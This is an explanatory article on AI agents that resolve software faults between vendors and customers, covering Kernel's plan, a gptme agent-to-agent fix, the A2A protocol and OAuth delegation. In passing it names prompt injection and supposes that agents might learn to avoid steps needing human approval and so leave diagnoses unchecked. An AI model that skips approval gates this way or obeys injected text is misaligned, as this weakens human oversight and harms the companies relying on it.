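# AI agents that resolve software faults between a vendor and a customer: exchange, trust and human approval

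## Two companies' agents working on one software fault

Most companies build their software partly from other companies' products. A web shop may rent its database from one supplier and its payment system from another. When the shop breaks, the cause may be in its own code, in a supplier's product or in a mismatch between the two, and nobody can see the whole system. Usually, an engineer at the shop files a support ticket describing the problem, someone at the supplier asks for details, and the two exchange messages until one of them finds the cause. AI agents can now investigate on both sides, and they might also be able to exchange the messages.

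An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a database or a messaging channel. The person or company it works for is its principal. The vendor is the company that supplies a product, and the customer is the company that uses it. The vendor's agent can typically read the product's source code and server records, while the customer's agent can read the program that depends on the product. An organisational boundary separates the two agents. Such a boundary exists where two parties have separate owners, secrets, permissions and liabilities, not merely separate computers.

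A log is a record of what a program did, such as the requests a server received and the errors it returned, and it often contains customer data or credentials. A reproduction, or "repro", is code and settings that make a reported fault happen again on demand. Engineers value it more than a description because they can run it and watch the failure. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase that waits for review before someone merges it into the code.

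### Feng's plan at Kernel

In *Customer support in the age of coding agents*, Eric Feng (2026) set out a plan for letting a vendor's agent and a customer's agent talk directly. Feng is a customer engineer at Kernel. The company's job advertisement for the same role, *Customer Engineer*, describes Kernel's product as cloud browser infrastructure for developers who want their AI agents to use the web.

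Feng says that companies that write code with agents ship changes faster, so something is always breaking, whether in their own code or in that of their vendors and customers. An agent can fix a bug within minutes of someone understanding it, but the fix may introduce new bugs. Feng sometimes has to ask a customer exactly when a fault occurred, because Kernel may have fixed it since. Written documentation goes out of date too quickly, so he no longer trains new support staff on it, and they work from the code instead.

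The requests have also changed, because customers' own agents now read the public documentation and do the setup. Feng seldom gets asked "How do I set up X?" Instead, customers tell him "This feature isn't working, tell me why", request server logs and expect Kernel to fix its code. Some contribute code to Kernel's open-source repositories themselves. In *What is Customer Engineering?* (2026), an essay from eight days earlier, Feng described the typical customer as someone whose agent has failed to fix a problem and who wants to know whether Kernel can see something the customer can't. He wrote that many of these conversations turn into people sending each other screenshots of Claude, Anthropic's model. The agents are already more or less communicating with each other through these people.

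This is one engineer's impression, and he gives no ticket counts. Kernel's customers also build AI agents, so they are probably some way ahead of the average software buyer in using them.

His working method is more concrete. For each conversation Feng opens a terminal session in a folder that holds all of Kernel's repositories, a file of standing instructions for the agent, and a set of prepared procedures for searching logs, databases and events. The agent investigates, then writes an explanation for Feng and a draft reply for the customer. One of the standing instructions is to provide code samples, and that line does most of the work in what follows:

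1. A customer reports a bug, and Feng's agent writes code to reproduce it.
2. If the fault appears, Kernel can study it directly.
3. If the code runs without trouble, Feng sends it to the customer and asks them to modify it until it fails.
4. The customer's agent compares the sample with the company's production code and looks for the difference that matters.

The last step works by elimination. If the sample works and the production code does not, the cause lies in something that differs between them, perhaps a version number, a setting or the order of two calls. The customer's agent can test those differences one at a time, and the customer never has to show Kernel its production code. Feng does not discuss one limit of this method, which is that some faults depend on heavy traffic or particular customer data that a short sample lacks.

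Engineers could always send snippets of code, as Feng concedes. His answer is that code now costs as little to produce as prose, so a support team can do this in every conversation. From there he takes what he calls the natural next step and puts an agent at each end. People would then guard three gates, a gate being a point where a message, action or code change waits for a person's decision. As Feng states them, people would:

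- verify that incoming messages are not malicious, where answering them calls for deeper investigation such as database access or running code;
- verify outgoing messages that may contain confidential information;
- verify pull requests that fix bugs in Kernel's own repositories.

All three gates protect Kernel, and it is an open question whether they are enough. A customer whose agent receives runnable code from a vendor needs its own checks, which the essay leaves to the customer, although the earlier essay describes a human auditor on each side. Feng applies the gate for incoming messages only to those that call for risky work. But an agent also reads messages that look harmless, and reading alone exposes it to prompt injection, which is text placed in material so that an agent treats it as an instruction.

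Feng thinks Kernel could, over time, let some outgoing replies go without human inspection, much as the code-review tool Cursor BugBot approves low-risk changes by itself. He also suspects that agents will learn to avoid "risky" steps, because those steps make them wait for a human, and that two agents could then open and close a case in minutes, leaving pull requests in one codebase or both. He presents this speed as a benefit, but an agent that avoids the database so it doesn't have to wait might also leave unchecked a diagnosis it could have checked there.

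Feng's essay reports no measured results, such as a count of cases solved or an error rate, and describes no attack that a gate stopped. In April 2026 he wrote that half of customer engineering at Kernel was building the system. He had looked at support products from Fin.ai, Pylon and Modem.dev, and argued that in infrastructure a support agent must be able to read, write and execute code to find out what is true. Kernel already runs agents inside unikernels, which are small virtual machines built around a single program, and he relies on these for isolation.

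### The comparison with Hanabi

Feng likens this kind of support to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own. Players need hints from each other to know which card to play, and the rules limit those hints. In Feng's analogy, policy and privacy rules limit what each side can share, and the next "play" is a code fix in either Kernel's codebase or the customer's.

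The picture is right that each party holds facts the other needs before it can act, but it reverses who sees what, since a company can see its own code and logs but not the other side's. Feng's earlier essay describes a bug in Kernel's live view that affected Apple's Safari browser. The view seemed unreliable about accepting input for the first few seconds, and Feng first thought the bug was minor. But 11% of one user's audience came through Safari, and that user's decision whether to use Kernel at all depended on the bug. Reading Kernel's source code would not have revealed this.

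The comparison with Hanabi is weaker on motives. Hanabi players share a single score, so no player gains from a misleading hint. A vendor and a customer both want the fault fixed, but they may disagree about whose code should change, who pays for the lost hours and how much each should reveal. For example, Feng proposes "product placement" in support replies, so that a customer with a bug in one Kernel feature gets a fix and a reminder that another Kernel feature would solve the problem. The reminder may be good advice, but it is also a sales message, so the customer's agent has to allow for the vendor's interest in selling.

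### A fault that two agents did resolve

*When Your Agent's Agent Finds a Bug* (Bob, 2026), written by one of the two agents involved, describes an incident of 28 February 2026 that shows how fast such an exchange can go. There was no organisational boundary between the agents, Bob and Gordon, so the incident also shows by contrast what such a boundary is. Both agents run on gptme, an open-source framework for building agents. The gptme project lists Bob, created in November 2024, as its first autonomous agent. Gordon is a copy of Bob's design on a separate virtual machine.

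At the start of each session, gptme runs a few commands and pastes their output into the agent's prompt to show the agent the state of its work. One command was `git status -vv`, which prints the full text of every pending change. Its output is usually a few kilobytes, but Gordon's workspace held large data files, so the command produced 409 kilobytes and the prompt grew to 497 kilobytes. The model rejected the prompt as too long, and every autonomous run failed this way for more than six hours.

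Gordon eventually traced the failure to a single line and sent Bob three messages in 90 seconds. In the first, Gordon named the line, proposed plain `git status` instead, and said it had already patched its own copy. Gordon then explained that a list of changed files was enough because an agent can look up the details when it needs them. In the last message, Gordon noted that a script in gptme's template for new agents used the same command, and suggested keeping such scripts in one shared place. About 25 minutes after reading the messages, Bob had committed fixes to its own repository, the gptme core and the template. Bob later merged the duplicate scripts, which removed 288 lines.

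According to the table at the end of the post, no human was involved during the fix, but one reviewed it afterwards. This is more accurate than the post's opening claim that all this happened "without any human involvement". The post reports that Erik, "our human", reviewed the pull request and noticed that Bob's own copy of the code already cut off long output at 10,000 characters, while Gordon's did not. He asked for a limit in the shared fix as well. Plain `git status` fixes the case Gordon hit, but without a limit, a workspace with enough changed files could still overflow the prompt.

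Human comments like this are not routine in the project. gptme's *PR lifecycle* (2026) reports that a maintainer followed up in the discussion thread on 11 of the 50 pull requests gptme had most recently merged by 25 July 2026. Most first responses came from bots, and the median time to first response was about 2.4 minutes. A maintainer can read a change without commenting, so the count of 11 is a poor measure of how many changes a person read.

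Bob and Gordon had separate machines and repositories, but they answered to the same person and shared a codebase. Bob could open the file and see the faulty line, so he hardly had to rely on Gordon's word. Their messages were text files in a shared, version-controlled mailbox, and Bob had no reason to wonder who was writing or whether the suggested change was a trick. If Gordon had belonged to a customer, the 409 kilobytes of output would have been that customer's unpublished work, and the company would have had to consider whether to send it as evidence. Someone might also have asked who should pay for six hours of failed runs. If gptme were a closed product on a vendor's servers, Gordon could not have found or patched the line. The case is good evidence that agents can write a precise bug report and act on one, but it provides very little evidence about trust between companies, because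 these agents did not need to trust each other.

### Customers' agents in late 2026

AI agents already deal with outside organisations, mostly by telephone and to run errands. Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced on 17 November that Google had made the Tasks feature of its Gemini assistant free in six countries, with new functions starting in the United States. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes how Gemini phoned two car dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a service appointment in under five minutes. It disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. Steele (2026), in *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*, reports that Gemini also needs human approval before it gives out payment or private account details.

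Meta's assistant Muse phones American restaurants, insurers and cable companies for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). Grok Bot goes further and negotiates bills, but under its terms the user remains legally responsible for the call (PYMNTS, 2026, *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*).

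Businesses have not settled on how to respond to outside agents. Any business can opt out of Gemini's calls. Steele notes that Amazon blocks Muse from shopping on its site and that United Airlines has announced a policy restricting outside agents. In *Your next customer may be an AI agent. Is your business ready?*, Wilson (2026) points to a Walmart gateway that lets authorised agents in.

Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, and Genesys, a maker of customer-service software, built a prototype agent that sends a person's complaint to a company without a telephone call. In Consumer Reports' *Prototyping Consumer‑Authorized Agents*, a person tells the agent something like "Tell AcmeShop their packaging was hard to recycle". The agent asks for any missing details, turns the complaint into the fields that a support system expects and delivers it through Genesys's programming interface. The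 builders chose this task because it is simple, as the sender does not log in and wants no remedy. Consumer Reports' *What Happens When an AI Agent Works for You?* describes a wider programme that runs from researching a purchase to returning it, and leaves negotiation and contact between several agents for later.

Errands like these offer only limited lessons about finding software faults. Someone who wants a car serviced on Friday knows what success looks like and can check the calendar. When an integration between two companies breaks, neither knows the cause, and the evidence is split between them. They may have to run each other's code to find the cause, and the fix can change software that thousands of other customers use. Handling restaurant bookings well would not show that an agent can do any of this safely.

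Technical support also has plenty of automation, but on the vendor's side. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, posting as rauchg, reported that the company's own agent resolved 87.6% of support cases autonomously. He expects AI to handle every case in which a customer needs guidance and to sort the remaining tickets, which will then go to coding agents. People do more of the work at Replit, which makes a coding platform. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in October 2026 that its agents assemble the technical context, and EconoTimes' *Replit Describes AI-Assisted Triage for Customer Support Requests* (2026) reports that employees still choose the reply and decide whether to ask for a code change.

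## What the agents send each other, and in what format

When a customer's program fails somewhere inside a vendor's product, each agent can read its own company's code and logs. The customer also knows its settings, the version of everything it has installed, and which users saw the failure. The vendor knows when it released each change and may have reports of the same problem from other customers. Neither company wants to share all of this, so each agent has to select a small amount of information that still lets the other side find the cause.

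A written description often leaves out too much. Someone who reports that "sessions sometimes close early" has already decided which facts matter, which is hard to know until the bug is nearly found. A failing script captures details its author never thought to mention, such as a setting left at its default. The receiving agent can run the script, ideally in a sandbox (an isolated environment without access to secrets or production systems). If the script fails for the customer but works for the vendor, the cause must depend on something outside the script, such as the network or the operating system.

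### A worked example

The following case is invented. A vendor rents out remote browser sessions, which customers control through the vendor's library. After a customer upgrades the library from version 4.1 to 4.2, about one session in twenty ends before its work is done. The customer's log shows only that the server closed the connection. The vendor's log shows that the server closed it after 30 seconds without a signal from the customer's program, which also happens when a customer's program crashes. Based on these logs, each side's agent could reasonably suspect the other side.

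The vendor's agent writes a minimal script that opens a session with version 4.2, loads a few pages over two minutes and closes the session. It runs the script 20 times and sees no failure. This is weak evidence. If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 5%:

- 20 clean runs have a chance of 0.95^20, or about 36%;
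- 59 clean runs have a chance of just under 5%;
- 90 clean runs have a chance of just under 1%.

So even if the script did contain the fault, 20 runs in a row would still be clean more than a third of the time. If the fault made only 1% of runs fail, the agent would need 459 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 1%.

The 36% is the probability of a clean result if the fault is present, not the probability that the fault is present. An agent that initially thought the script was as likely as not to contain the fault should still put the probability at about 26% after 20 clean runs, and at about 1% after 90. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that the fault would appear as often in testing as in production. If the fault only appears under heavy traffic, 90 clean runs under light traffic are very weak evidence that it is absent.

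The vendor's agent therefore runs the script 90 times, again without a failure, and sends it to the customer's agent with the results. The customer's agent then changes the script step by step towards its production code, keeping each change and running the script 90 times after each one:

1. It switches to the version of the programming language that the customer uses, and no run fails.
2. It copies in the production settings, and no run fails.
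3. It draws sessions from a shared pool, as production does, and no run fails.
4. It adds the production code that processes large documents, which stops the program from doing anything else for eight seconds, and 11 of the 90 runs fail.

The number of runs matters because the changes accumulate. Suppose the shared pool had been the real cause, with a failure rate of 5%. With only 20 runs per step, the agent would have had a 36% chance of missing it and might then have blamed the document code. With 90 runs, that chance is about 1%. This requires 450 sessions across both companies, or 15 hours if they run one after another. If there had been 32 differences to test, the agent could have applied half of them at a time and found the cause in five rounds.

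The last change is enough for the vendor's agent to find the cause in the source code. The library regularly sends a short signal to show that the customer's program is still running. Version 4.1 sent it every 10 seconds, and version 4.2 sends it every 25 seconds to save traffic. The customer's program can't send the signal while processing a large document. The longest gap between signals was 18 seconds under 4.1 but can reach 33 seconds under 4.2, which exceeds the server's limit of 30.

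This also explains why most sessions finish. A session ends early only if a signal is due in the first three seconds of the eight-second pause, which happens about 3 times in 25 (12%). If 40% of production sessions include a large document, about 5% of all sessions end early.

Once the agents know this, they no longer need 90 runs. They can start the pause 24 seconds into the session, so that the first signal goes out after 32 seconds. The script then fails every time with version 4.2 and never with 4.1.

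The vendor could fix the fault by shortening the interval again, or the customer could fix it by processing documents in a separate program so that the signals keep going out. Changing the library would also protect other customers with slow programs, but the customer could probably change its own code the same day. The script shows where the two programs conflict, but not which company should make the change.

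In the whole exchange, the customer has sent a modified script, some run counts and perhaps the identifiers of a few failed sessions, so that the vendor's agent can look up those sessions in its own logs. The script contains the customer's settings and the code that processes large documents, but none of the other production code. The customer's agent could have withheld the document code too, by replacing it with an eight-second pause.

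### What studies of bug reports show

*What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?* (Khatib, Mathews and colleagues, 2026) examines which of 27 features of a report were associated with a successful repair. The study used a statistical model to analyse the results of 87 repair agents on 433 issues, which are reports or requests that people have filed with a project. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 tasks from open-source projects. Each task has tests that a correct change must pass.

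Vaughan (2026), in a commentary also called *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*, lists the effect sizes as odds ratios, which are factors that multiply the odds of success. If an agent has an even chance of repairing a fault from a report without a reproduction script, an odds ratio of 2.52 means it would have about a 72% chance with a similar report that includes one.

Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, 2026) asked nearly the same question in the same month. They picked out the 441 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, labelled the information in each by hand, and ran one repair agent on them with three models. The main odds ratios from the two studies are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

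| Feature of the report | Khatib and colleagues | Bruno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested fix | 3.61 (2.01–6.47) | 3.97 as code (1.21–13.01); 3.16 in words (1.41–7.07) |
| Reproduction | 2.52 for a script (1.41–4.51) | 1.89 for steps (0.70–5.12) |
| Name of the faulty file | 2.33 (1.18–4.60) | 2.75 (0.66–11.52) |
| Greater length, per standard deviation | 0.49 (0.35–0.68) | 0.64 (0.43–0.94) |

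Both studies found that a suggested fix was associated with the largest gain and that agents did worse with longer reports. But the studies used almost the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. They differ on reproduction steps, probably because they counted different things. Khatib and colleagues separated executable scripts from steps written in prose and found that the prose steps contributed little. Bruno and colleagues put all reproduction steps under one label, and 85% of the reports had them, which left few reports without them for comparison.

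These are correlations, and they can mislead. A person who can write a short failing script may have hit a simple bug, and a person who suggests a fix may have already found the cause. Bruno and colleagues compared 114 suggested fixes with the developers' actual repairs and found that 68 described the complete solution, so much of the benefit of a suggested fix may come from giving the agent the answer.

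Vaughan also concludes, without enough support, that the quality of the report matters three times as much as the choice of agent. The variance between issues was about three times the variance between agents, but the variance between issues also includes differences in how hard the faults are to repair.

Both groups also experimented with removing information from a report without changing the fault, which gives better evidence about causes. Khatib and colleagues tried 17 alterations on problems from another collection, SWE-bench Pro, with two models, Qwen and Gemma. By Vaughan's figures, removing references to files cut the solve rate by 39.5 percentage points for Qwen and 28.6 for Gemma. Removing section headings, with no loss of content, lowered it by 30.4 points for Qwen and 9.6 for Gemma. Vaughan's diagram sets the full report at 100%, so these drops seem to be measured only on problems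 that the models had already solved. If so, they probably overstate the effect somewhat, since a model doesn't solve the same problem on every attempt.

When information was missing, Qwen searched more widely and sometimes used up its allowed turns, while Gemma chose a plausible interpretation early and patched the code to match. In a support case, Gemma's approach is arguably worse for the other company, because it can produce a fix that is presented with confidence but addresses the wrong problem.

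Bruno and colleagues tested the effect of removing information from 65 reports that contained every main kind. Removing the reproduction steps and the expected behaviour together made no significant difference to success. Removing suggested fixes lowered the odds of success by about a third, and also removing the clues about location lowered them by more than half in total. Among the suggested fixes, removing a complete solution reduced success by 11%, while removing a partial one made no difference.

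A failing script is probably more useful between companies than it was in these experiments, though neither study tested that. In the experiments, the agent had the whole repository and could often reproduce the fault from the source code alone. In the worked example, the vendor's agent can't do this, because the fault needs the customer's eight-second pause.

Finding a fault is often harder than repairing it, and even a strong model can benefit greatly from someone else's account of what went wrong. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must find and fix bugs in a codebase, the model Sol 5.6 scored 2.9% when it had to find the bugs unaided and 75.3% when it was given information from the original issue reports.

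The closest evidence to a real exchange is *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Outsiders send these reports to maintainers, who look after the project and decide whether each bug is real. The odds of a report being valid were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped reproduce the bug, and 1.42 times as high when it had helped diagnose it. Using AI to write up the report was not linked to a similar increase. These results are also correlational, but they fit the idea that AI helps more by testing a problem than by describing it.

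A reproduction can run and still be wrong. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproductions and 5.14% of the others. For example, a script may fail because it misuses the library, and an agent can easily mistake that failure for the customer's bug. Before looking for a cause, the vendor's agent should check that the script fails with the same error as production.

Liu and colleagues followed their own advice on reproducing and verifying bugs when they sent 53 reports of bugs that AI had discovered. By the time of writing, maintainers had given a definite verdict on only 39 of these reports, confirming 37. In the full dataset, maintainers had confirmed about a quarter of reports. A typical customer's agent may not do as well as these researchers, who were careful and motivated.

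### The Agent2Agent protocol

The agents could exchange all of this by email or through a support ticket. The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is an open standard that gives them a common format, so two companies don't have to design their own. Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August 2025. The project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 and moved that August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation.

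*A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so a customer's agent doesn't see the tools, memory or plans of the vendor's agent. This suits companies that want to keep such details private. A separate standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an agent to tools and databases. In the worked example, the vendor's agent might use MCP to search its own server logs and A2A to tell the customer's agent what it found.

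A2A standardises four things:

- An agent card is a file that describes an agent, including its skills, its address and how to log in. The agent publishes it at a fixed path on its company's website.
- A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a current state, a history of messages and any results.
- A message is one communication between the agents. It can contain text, a file, a web link or structured data.
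- An artifact is something that the task produces, such as a script, a report or a proposed code change.

In the worked example, the customer's agent first fetches the vendor's card and looks for a suitable skill, such as diagnosing session faults. The card lists, in order of preference, the connection methods the vendor's agent supports, and the customer's agent takes the first one it can use. It then sends a message with a short description of the problem, the two library versions and the identifiers of some failed sessions.

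According to A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, the vendor's agent can answer a simple question with a single message, which ends the interaction. For anything longer, it creates a task. Version 1.0 of the protocol has eight task states, plus an "unspecified" value. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* classes four of the states as terminal, meaning the task is over, and two as interrupted, meaning it is waiting for something.

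| State | Kind | What it could mean in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Active | The vendor's agent has received the request but not begun |
| Working | Active | It is searching server logs or running the script |
| Input required | Interrupted | It has sent the script and needs the customer's agent to modify it |
| Authorisation required | Interrupted | It needs permission to open the customer's session records |
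| Completed | Terminal | It has delivered a diagnosis and a proposed fix |
| Failed | Terminal | An error stopped the investigation |
| Cancelled | Terminal | The customer has withdrawn the request |
| Rejected | Terminal | The vendor's agent has declined the work |

The vendor's agent would send the minimal script as an artifact, and the task would then wait for input. The customer's agent would reply under the same task identifier, attaching the modified script and the run counts. The vendor's agent would then resume work, find the change to the signal interval and return a proposed fix as another artifact. The status "completed" means only that the vendor's agent has finished its task. The customer's sessions may keep failing until somebody merges and installs the fix. If they still fail afterwards, the customer's agent has to open a new task, but it can use the same context identifier,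 which groups related tasks.

An agent uses the authorisation state when it needs a credential or a person's approval, according to the second part of Ghumare's guide, *A2A v1.0* (Agentic AI Foundation). If the agent that receives the request is itself working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain. The state alone grants no permission, and a credential granted during one interruption does not automatically cover later messages. The guide advises sending credentials through a separate channel, because every agent in the chain could read them if they travelled with the task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, so the vendor and customer have to settle these terms themselves.

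Software investigations can take a long time. In the worked example, 90 runs of a two-minute script take three hours if they run one after another. A2A gives the customer's agent three ways to follow the work:

- It can ask for the current state at intervals, which is simple but may mean a delay before it notices a change.
- It can keep a connection open and receive updates as they happen, which works until the connection drops.
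- It can register a web address, known as a webhook, to which the vendor's agent sends each update.

Webhooks suit a three-hour test best. The vendor's agent should try again if a delivery fails, so the same update may arrive twice. The customer's system has to recognise the duplicate, or it might start another 90 runs. The vendor's agent should also refuse to send updates to private network addresses, since an attacker could otherwise use a webhook to reach systems inside a company's network. The vendor has to store its tasks in a database, because the standard example code keeps them in memory, where a restart would erase them. Version 1.0 also lets an agent list its tasks, so a customer's agent that has lost a task's identifier can find the task again.

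A2A specifies little about the content of an investigation and has no standard field for a failing script, a failure rate or the number of clean runs. The customer's agent can put "11 failures in 90 runs" into a message as structured data, but the companies must agree on the field names or rely on the models to interpret them. Skills on an agent card have names, tags and examples but no shared definitions, so a customer's agent has to judge whether one vendor's "session diagnosis" is the same service as another's "connection support".

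### What Eon had to add

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026), Rachel Neriya Schifter describes some practical gaps in A2A. She works at Eon, a cloud data company whose assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a business's data. About twenty specialist agents run inside Buzz. Eon connected three more through A2A. One holds production credentials that Buzz should not have, and another is a category for agents that customers might build.

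A2A had no proper place to record who was asking a question. Eon needed this because people in different roles may see different data, and a term like "active customer" can mean different things to different teams. Without the person's identity, the second agent would answer as if a general service account had asked. Eon's engineers put the user's identity inside the context identifier, which the receiving agent unpacked. This worked because Eon controlled both agents, but two separate companies can't rely on it. Version 1.0 of A2A also discourages clients from inventing these identifiers unless they know how the server will treat them.

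In the worked example, a request for session records might come from an engineer on the affected project or from a contractor who should not see them. The vendor's agent would have to be told which, with some evidence that the answer is true. Providing that evidence is harder than adding a field for the requester's role to the message.

Eon's biggest difficulty was provenance, meaning a record of where an answer came from. In Schifter's example, an agent reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week. A second person can't check that figure without knowing which data the agent used and how it counted. Eon wrote an extension to A2A that sends this information with the answer. But A2A has no registry where another company could look up what the extension means, so an outside agent would need custom code to interpret it.

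A claim of "90 clean runs" has the same weakness. Along with the claim, the vendor's agent should send the exact script, the library version, the times of the runs and the raw output. The customer's agent could then repeat the test or notice, for example, that all 90 runs used version 4.1. Such details make a claim easier to check, though an agent could still fabricate the output.

Schifter reports that three more problems appeared in production and that A2A added ways for the system to fail. She would still choose A2A again, mainly because Eon's customers can connect a new agent without waiting for Eon to release new code. Eon still runs version 0.3 of the protocol and owns both ends of the connections she describes in most detail, so its experience is only a partial test of version 1.0 between unrelated organizations.

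### Adoption and the case for ordinary interfaces

The published figures on A2A's adoption don't show how many vendors and customers use it to investigate faults together. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the standard, but an organisation can back a standard without using it. The project also says that A2A runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, without giving the number of deployments. Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft have built support for A2A into their platforms, so their customers can use it. Ghumare adds that the specification had about 25,000 stars on GitHub in August 2026, but stars are closer to bookmarks than to installations.

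Sceptics argue that ordinary interfaces are enough, because a vendor can let agents open a support ticket, attach a script and check for replies through its existing web interface. Bob and Gordon resolved their fault with text files in a shared mailbox, and the Consumer Reports prototype sent complaints through an existing support system's interface. Schifter concedes that custom web interfaces would have worked for two of Eon's three cases, although her team would have had to build and maintain login, retry and task-tracking features for each one. She thinks the third case, an agent that a customer brings from outside, needed a standard that neither side had written for the other.

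That third case looks most like a vendor and a customer who have never worked together. A customer with 40 vendors would also rather not maintain 40 connections. But coding agents have made such connections much easier to write, which weakens the argument for a common standard. For two companies that already share a ticket system, attaching the script to a ticket is probably good enough. There is decent evidence that the contents of a bug report affect whether an agent can fix the fault, but none so far that sending the same contents through A2A improves the diagnosis.

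## Identity, authority and truth of a message

Suppose the customer in the worked example is a company called Acme. As a stopgap, the vendor offers to raise the server's time limit for Acme's sessions from 30 seconds to 35, just above the 33-second gap that caused the fault. A crashed program would then keep its rented browser five seconds longer, adding slightly to Acme's bill. The vendor's agent asks for approval and gets this reply: "I act for Acme, and Acme approves this change. Our programs never pause for more than eight seconds, so 35 is enough."

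The vendor needs to know who sent the reply, whether the sender was entitled to decide this for Acme, and whether the claims in it are true. A good answer to one question doesn't settle the next:

- An outsider who has seen the support thread could send the reply from an address that resembles Acme's. Even if Acme would have agreed, the vendor would be changing a customer's settings at a stranger's request.
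- The reply could come from Acme's own diagnostic agent, using Acme's real credentials. But Acme only lets this agent share logs and run scripts, and a manager has to approve anything that raises the bill.
- The manager could have given the agent the right to approve small changes like this one. The sender is then both genuine and entitled. But a few of Acme's largest documents take 15 seconds to process, and the agent never tested them. The gap between signals can reach 40 seconds, so some sessions will still drop.

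The message "Acme approves this change" can be either an approval or a report of one. If Acme's manager has left the decision to the agent, sending the message is the approval, and it can't be false. If the agent is only passing on the manager's decision, the message is a report and can be wrong, for example if the manager actually wrote "fine, but try it on the test account first". The vendor can't tell from the wording which case applies, so it has to know what authority the agent has. Whether a valid approval legally binds Acme is a separate question.

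A claim can be true even if the sender is unknown. If a stranger sends a script and says it always fails with version 4.2, the vendor can test this by running the script in a sandbox. Identity and authority matter most for approvals and for requests to see or change something.

### Sharing the company's own key

The easiest way to connect Acme's agent to the vendor is to give it the API key that Acme's programs already use. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. If the agent uses the same key, the vendor can't distinguish it from anything else that uses that key.

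The agent may only need to read session records, but it can do everything Acme's key allows, such as deleting records or changing settings. If a record disappears, the vendor's log shows only the key, so neither company can tell from the log whether the agent, an engineer or a thief was responsible. To stop the agent, Acme has to cancel the key, which also stops every other program that depends on it.

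*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agents because they carry no identity, usually last a long time, and work for anyone who copies them. If the vendor allows it, Acme could create a second key with fewer permissions for the agent, then limit and cancel the agent's access separately. That would solve a good part of the problem, but this key still wouldn't show which person the agent was working for, and a thief could still use it.

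### A token that names the person and the agent

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets, for example, a calendar service read someone's flight bookings without knowing their airline password. An authorisation server checks who is asking and issues a token, a credential that other servers accept for a limited purpose. The standard was designed for people using ordinary applications, and *AI Identity* (2026) argues that the unmodified standard pushes developers either to let an agent reuse the person's own token or to give it a broad fixed key.

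Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the proposed internet standard also known as RFC 8693, distinguish impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates Dana, an engineer at Acme, looks exactly like Dana to the vendor. Her token might limit what the agent can do, but the record would show only her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and acts as her representative. The exchange works as follows:

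1. Dana logs in to the authorisation server and receives a token that identifies her.
2. The agent has a separate token that identifies the agent.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the authorisation server and asks for a new one, which it wants to use only for reading session records at the vendor.
4. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for Dana. Her token can include that permission in a field called `may_act`.
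5. The server issues the new token, and the agent attaches it to its requests.

The new token could contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | dana@acme.example | The person or company the agent represents |
| `act` (actor) | acme-diagnostics-agent | The agent making the request |
| `aud` (audience) | The vendor's diagnostic service | The only place the token is valid |
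| `scope` | `sessions:read` | What the agent may do there |
| `exp` (expiry) | 15 minutes after issue | When the token stops working |

The subject could also be Acme itself. With this token, the vendor's server can refuse a request to change the time limit, because the scope covers only reading. The server's log can record both Dana and the agent, and Acme can revoke the agent's access without affecting Acme's other programs. The token also has a field meant for the user's identity, which Eon had to put inside an A2A context identifier.

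Cancelling Dana's original token doesn't automatically cancel the new one, because the standard treats the exchange as a single event. Short lifetimes reduce this risk, and one example token in the standard expires after 60 seconds. If the agent passes the job to another agent, the token can list both. Under the standard, earlier agents are listed only as a history, and the vendor's server ignores them when it decides on access.

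Two companies usually have separate authorisation servers. When they do, Kasselman and colleagues recommend a two-stage exchange. The agent gets a signed grant from Acme's server, then presents it to the vendor's server, which issues a token for access to the vendor's records. This works only if the vendor has already decided to trust grants signed by Acme's server.

### The 2025 proposal and the current drafts

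RFC 8693 doesn't specify what a token should reveal about the agent or why one company should trust another's server. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. A user's ID token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limits. The person signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where to check whether the person has revoked it. In an ordinary token exchange, the vendor relies on the authorisation server to confirm that Dana delegated the task, but under this proposal it can also check Dana's own signature.

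South and colleagues want the agents on both sides to verify each other. In one of their examples, a hospital's agent sends a claim to an insurer's agent. Without verification, an impostor could file false claims, or the insurer's agent could reject valid ones because it can't confirm where they came from.

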